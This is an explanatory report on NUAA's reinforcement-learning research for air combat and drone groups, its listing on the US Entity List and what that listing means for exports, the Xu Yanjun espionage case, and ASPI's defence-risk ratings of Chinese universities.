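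A study from Northwestern Polytechnical University, *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026), used an even simpler model that kept the drone at a fixed altitude. Fu and Yang reported that the drone completed 88 per cent of its simulated missions, but the simulation was two-dimensional.

The sensing in Zhou and colleagues' simulation is more realistic because it includes errors, but the program still receives all twelve numbers at every step, whereas a real drone can lose sight of another aircraft altogether. Drone groups have a similar problem with communication. If a lead drone flies at 20 metres per second and its position reaches the others 0.2 seconds late, they will place it 4 metres behind its true position.

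Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* that a program trained against fixed opponents can become too specialised in beating them. This probably applies to the NUAA study, which shows a separate learning curve for each of its four opponents. The results don't indicate how the drone would handle a fifth opponent.

In *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat* (2025), a program from another Chinese research team faced a harder test, human opponents, and won more than 75 per cent of its fights, though both sides were flying in a simulator. *Advancing Autonomous BVR Air Combat* (2026) states that its method still depends on a high-fidelity simulation and is sensitive to errors in the model.

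Programs trained in simulation can fly real aircraft, at least small ones. *Learning safe and decentralized flight for aerial swarms* (2026), which is not an NUAA paper, reports that a group of real four-rotor drones flew with a program trained in simulation and needed no further training. *GaussFly* addresses the difference between simulated and real camera images. The "Gaussian fields" in its full title are a way to rebuild a real place on a computer from photographs, so that the training images look more like what a drone's camera would record. Zhou and colleagues name better aircraft models and the transfer from simulation to flight as priorities for future work.

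A program trained with reinforcement learning has also flown a full-sized military jet in a test in the United States. In September 2023 it flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots were on board the X-62A.

There is no comparable public evidence for NUAA. The closest is its joint drone project with the PLA Air Force Aviation University, but the project summary does not identify the control software. The Qizhi-5 tilt-rotor has flown under automatic control, but NUAA has not linked it to any of these papers. NUAA methods may have flown on military aircraft in tests that remain secret. However, the published papers on learned air combat and drone groups describe early-stage research. A usable system would still need suitable onboard computers, extensive flight tests and a safe response when the program makes a mistake.

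## US export controls and the databases that rate its defence ties

The United States has restricted exports to NUAA since 18 December 2020, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the university to its Entity List. BIS, which controls exports of civil goods with military uses, requires exporters to get a licence before sending US goods, software or technology to organisations on the list.

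A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides who goes on the Entity List. The State, Defense and Energy departments also have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the rule that added NUAA, says the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

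The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a university on the list. But the rule that added NUAA also removed Ben Gurion University in Israel, at that university's request, after almost 24 years on the list.

### The stated case against NUAA

The rule added 77 organisations and people, most of them Chinese. In a single sentence, BIS listed NUAA, two other universities and two companies for "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" in support of PLA programmes. It did not identify the items, suppliers, dates or programmes there, or specify which of the five acquired what. BIS used the same wording for 25 research institutes of China's state shipbuilding group.

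Other universities in the rule faced different accusations, some of them much more specific:

| University | Stated ground | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| NUAA, Beijing Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Acquiring US items for PLA programmes | None |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Direct part in developing and producing advanced weapons | No weapon named |
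| Tianjin University | Theft of trade secrets from US companies | Two victims, five people and a 2015 indictment |

BIS therefore accused the Beijing telecommunications university of helping to make weapons, but accused NUAA only of obtaining goods. NUAA has built military drones, but BIS did not list it for building them, so the listing is not an official finding that NUAA develops weapons.

The two companies, Nanjing Asset Management and Jiangsu Hengxiang Science and Education Equipment, share NUAA's street address, 29 Yudao Street. The rule lists "Jiangsu Southern Airlines Hengxiang" as an alias of the second company. "Southern Airlines" is probably a mistranslation of Nanhang, which is short for both NUAA and the airline China Southern. An equipment company on campus would be a natural way to buy foreign instruments, so US officials may have traced purchases through it, but BIS has not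 published evidence confirming this.

### What happens to a shipment

Suppose NUAA orders an ordinary laboratory microscope from a US company, which can sell the same model to most Chinese universities without a licence.

1. The company checks the buyer's name and address and finds NUAA on the list.
2. NUAA's entry requires a licence for every item subject to the US export rules, so the microscope needs one, however basic it is.
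3. The company looks for a licence exception, such as those for some low-value shipments. None is available for NUAA.
4. The company applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a "presumption of denial".

Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. If the item is sensitive in its own right, a second policy also applies. According to BIS's *Entity List* guidance, the bureau will refuse the licence if either policy requires denial. Many companies would probably turn down the order rather than apply.

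The rule also covers purchases through a dealer. A German dealer would need a licence to re-export the American microscope to NUAA, and a Shanghai dealer would need one to transfer it to NUAA within China.

A microscope designed and built in Germany usually doesn't need a US licence, unless it contains enough controlled US parts or depends on US technology in certain ways. BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) gave some Chinese companies, including the server maker Inspur, an extra designation that extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made products. NUAA did not receive this designation, so it can still buy a good deal of equipment from other countries, subject to those countries' own controls.

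US export rules generally do not cover information that is already public, or the results of basic research that scientists are free to publish. Despite the listing, an American engineer can write a paper with NUAA colleagues or speak at a conference there, but sending them unpublished design data could require a licence. The listing also does not freeze NUAA's money or bar its staff from the United States.

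American universities often go further than the law requires. The University of Georgia's export office must vet research collaborations with listed institutions and visitors from them, according to UGA's *Foreign Universities*. The University of Central Florida also lists NUAA as a high-risk institution (UCF, 2023), and Iowa State University includes it in *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern*. A professor may drop a lawful project because approval looks slow or uncertain.

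### The current entry and the affiliates rule

NUAA's original entry listed three addresses, two in Nanjing and one in Liyang. In March 2023 BIS added six addresses and five aliases, which are the names of NUAA institutes: the Aerospace Engineering Research Institute, the Qinhuai Innovation Research Institute and the research institutes in Shenzhen, Suzhou and Wuxi. Naming them makes it harder for a seller to treat an institute in another city as a separate customer.

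This was a practical problem at Beihang, another of the Seven Sons. Kharon's *Chinese aerospace institute added to U.S. export control list* describes how a Beihang affiliate in Ningbo acquired Western technology for years before the same 2023 rule named it. BIS has not accused NUAA's institutes of this.

A June 2026 copy of NUAA's entry on Base, a commercial screening site, still shows a licence requirement for all items, with a presumption of denial. It lists eight addresses, although the two rules together list nine. The difference may come from how the site compiles its data, so exporters should rely on the official list.

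In September 2025 BIS issued an "affiliates rule" that automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on the list. BIS (2025) explained that listed owners' shares are added together. The rule would therefore cover a drone company owned 30 per cent by NUAA and 20 per cent by Nanjing University of Science and Technology. It would cover Qizhi Aviation Technology, which built the Qizhi-5 tilt-rotor, only if NUAA or other listed owners held at least half the shares. The NUAA professor who founded the company is not on the list, so his shares would not count.

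BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, an older test applies, under which the restrictions cover organisations named on the list and any branches that are not legally distinct from them, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule*. A separate company wholly owned by NUAA could therefore buy US goods under the ordinary rules, unless BIS had listed it by name. But if the company were only buying on NUAA's behalf, NUAA's own restrictions would still apply.

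The rule's future probably depends more on trade talks than on evidence about any university. China extended the suspension of some of its measures against US companies for two months from 10 November 2026 and linked the decision to its latest consultations with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Neither suspension changes NUAA's own listing.

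### The Xu Yanjun case

The best-documented link between NUAA and espionage predates the listing and involves Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. According to US Justice Department documents, he sought aviation technology from Western companies by inviting their experts to China, often to give a university talk.

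In March 2017 an NUAA official invited an engineer from GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, to speak at the university. The engineer gave a presentation in Nanjing about two months later. There he met Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for a science association. Xu and his colleagues paid the engineer a fee and covered his travel costs.

The FBI learned of the visit, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. In January 2018 Xu asked him about engine specifications and the design process. With GE's help, the engineer sent a two-page document marked as proprietary. Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and arranged to meet him in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived on 1 April 2018, and Belgium extradited him to the United States that October.

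A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. Prosecutors said he wanted GE's composite fan technology, which makes engines lighter. A year later, a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. China's foreign ministry had called the accusations fabricated.

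The case shows that an intelligence officer used an NUAA invitation as cover and that somebody at the university helped arrange it. Prosecutors did not charge NUAA, and the case leaves unclear how much the university's leaders knew. The 2020 listing does not mention the case, although the same rule cites an indictment against people linked to Tianjin University.

### How the ASPI tracker rates universities

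The China Defence Universities Tracker, a database from ASPI, is meant to help foreign universities, companies and governments assess possible partners. It has no legal force. It rates each institution's risk as low, medium, high or very high, according to how close the institution is to China's military and security services. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* lists the main factors:

- the number of defence research topics and defence laboratories
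- partnerships with the defence industry
- the government agency that supervises the institution
- known cases of espionage or other alleged misconduct.

ASPI's analysts can add other factors case by case. They rated Shanghai University high risk partly because of its links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China seas. ASPI explains each rating at the top of the profile but publishes no weights for the factors, so outsiders cannot recalculate a rating.

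NUAA's rating is almost certainly "very high". When the tracker launched in 2019, its top category held 92 institutions, including 20 civilian universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Warning over collaboration risk Chinese universities*. The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities* reported that Seven Sons universities were in this category and had top-secret security credentials, which could mean all seven or only the five with known links to the Australian National University. ASPI has since updated its ratings to reflect growing defence research, so a lower rating for NUAA is unlikely.

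NUAA also rates high on nearly every factor on public evidence such as its supervision by MIIT, its defence disciplines, its joint centres with AVIC and the Xu case, so a reader could reach much the same rating without the tracker. The security credentials are harder to check. ASPI reports that some Chinese websites it cited disappeared after 2019. It has kept the dead links because a few were the last public evidence of an institution's clearance level.

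Ratings of other institutions can rest on less evidence. Profiles in an older version of ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, preserved in a Luxembourg cybersecurity file, listed laboratories, research topics and supervising agencies. For Anhui University, ASPI cited a 2019 agreement between Anhui province and SASTIND and inferred that the university would do more defence research. NUAA's record is far longer, so its rating depends much less on such predictions.

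The September 2025 expansion added about 20 institutions and new material on more than 60. It covers research rankings and partnerships with Russia, as well as corporate ties and technology purchases through the data company WireScreen. The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* reported that dozens of leading Chinese universities had deepened research partnerships with state defence manufacturers.

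The full tracker now requires a paid licence. According to ASPI's *Help & Support*, the charge keeps the project sustainable and discourages others from republishing its work. Three profiles are free, but NUAA's is not. The paywall makes the evidence harder to challenge, particularly for a small university that wants to check one possible partner.

ASPI's release notes are public, and they show what it added to NUAA's profile in 2026:

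| Release | Addition |
|---|---|
| June | Memorandum of understanding with Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of design software |
| July | Agreements with Hanoi University of Science and Technology |
| July | Agreement with the Beijing Institute of Aeronautical Materials, part of China's state engine group |
| August | Agreement with an air traffic authority and an airport group in Hainan |
| November | Aviation safety agreement to set up a research institute in Kazakhstan |

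ASPI listed only the agreement on aeronautical materials under "Defence and Security Links", so a project's inclusion in NUAA's profile is not evidence that the project is military.

### Lists from other governments

NUAA also appears to be on two lists that affect research grants. The US Defense Department keeps one under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law. It names foreign institutions that the department connects with improper technology transfer and similar conduct, and the department uses it when reviewing grants. The other is Canada's list of "named research organisations". Canadian federal funders will not support work in sensitive technologies if a researcher on the project has a current affiliation with a listed organisation or receives money from one.

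Japan's end-user list is closer to an export control. It names foreign organisations that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction or missiles, and exporters may need a licence to send them goods that would otherwise not require one. It is not clear whether the current edition includes NUAA.

A separate Pentagon list covers "Chinese military companies". The June 2026 edition includes AVIC and COMAC, according to ASPI. Both work with NUAA, but their listing places no restrictions on the university.

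The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) keeps a database that sorts Chinese institutions by type instead of scoring their risk. It puts Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology in its "Seven Sons" category. Membership of the Seven Sons is a matter of record, so putting a university in that category is a narrower claim than rating its risk.

### Objections and replies

One objection to the tracker is that it rates a whole university for the work of some of its laboratories. Much of NUAA's research is civil, but under a single rating an airliner safety project carries the same warning as an attack drone project.

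ASPI replies that the tracker is "not a blacklist" and that users should adapt the ratings to their needs. A college that wants a summer language programme, for example, has less to worry about than a large research university. But ASPI also suggests that governments use the ratings to help shape export controls, where a label on a whole university can have much broader effects. The label is easier to justify for NUAA than for most universities because so many of its graduates go into defence, but it is still a better reason to examine a project than to reject it.

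Critics also point to ASPI's funding. The US State Department helped pay for the tracker's launch in 2019, and ASPI is a company owned by the Australian government. ASPI says it produces the tracker independently, under its own editorial standards. Its funders have an interest in the subject, but much of the evidence comes from Chinese universities and government agencies, so it is useful regardless of who paid to collect it. The paywall and the dead links are more serious problems because they prevent readers from checking that evidence.

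The loss of civil science is harder to assess. Fault-tolerant control, for example, is useful on airliners as well as military drones. ASPI argues that universities have managed such risks badly, and reports that the PLA sent more than 2,500 scientists to train and work abroad between 2007 and 2017, some under civilian cover. Because these were military scientists, the figure is little help in judging the risk from an ordinary NUAA researcher.

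Beijing objected to the December 2020 listings and accused Washington of using national security as a pretext to hold back Chinese companies. NUAA does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the accusation about its purchases.

### Effects on purchases and collaboration

There is little evidence on whether the listing changed what NUAA buys. The best test would compare its purchases of US instruments before and after December 2020, using tender notices or customs records. A fall would not prove that the listing reduced them, since NUAA could have switched to Chinese suppliers for other reasons or bought American goods through intermediaries. BIS does not publish licence decisions for individual universities. WireScreen's procurement data may help, but it is behind ASPI's paywall.

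Joint papers are easier to count, but simply comparing their numbers before and after the listing would also be misleading. The pandemic stopped most travel in 2020, just before the listing took effect, and American universities were already becoming more cautious about China. A fair study would compare NUAA with similar Chinese universities that BIS did not list.

NUAA still works with foreign partners despite the listing. One of its researchers co-wrote the 2026 *GaussFly* paper with a colleague in Singapore, and the university has recent agreements with partners in France, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Its memorandum with Dassault Systèmes is the most relevant to export controls, because aircraft designers use the company's software. The memorandum does not prove a sale, and any software subject to US rules would still need a licence.
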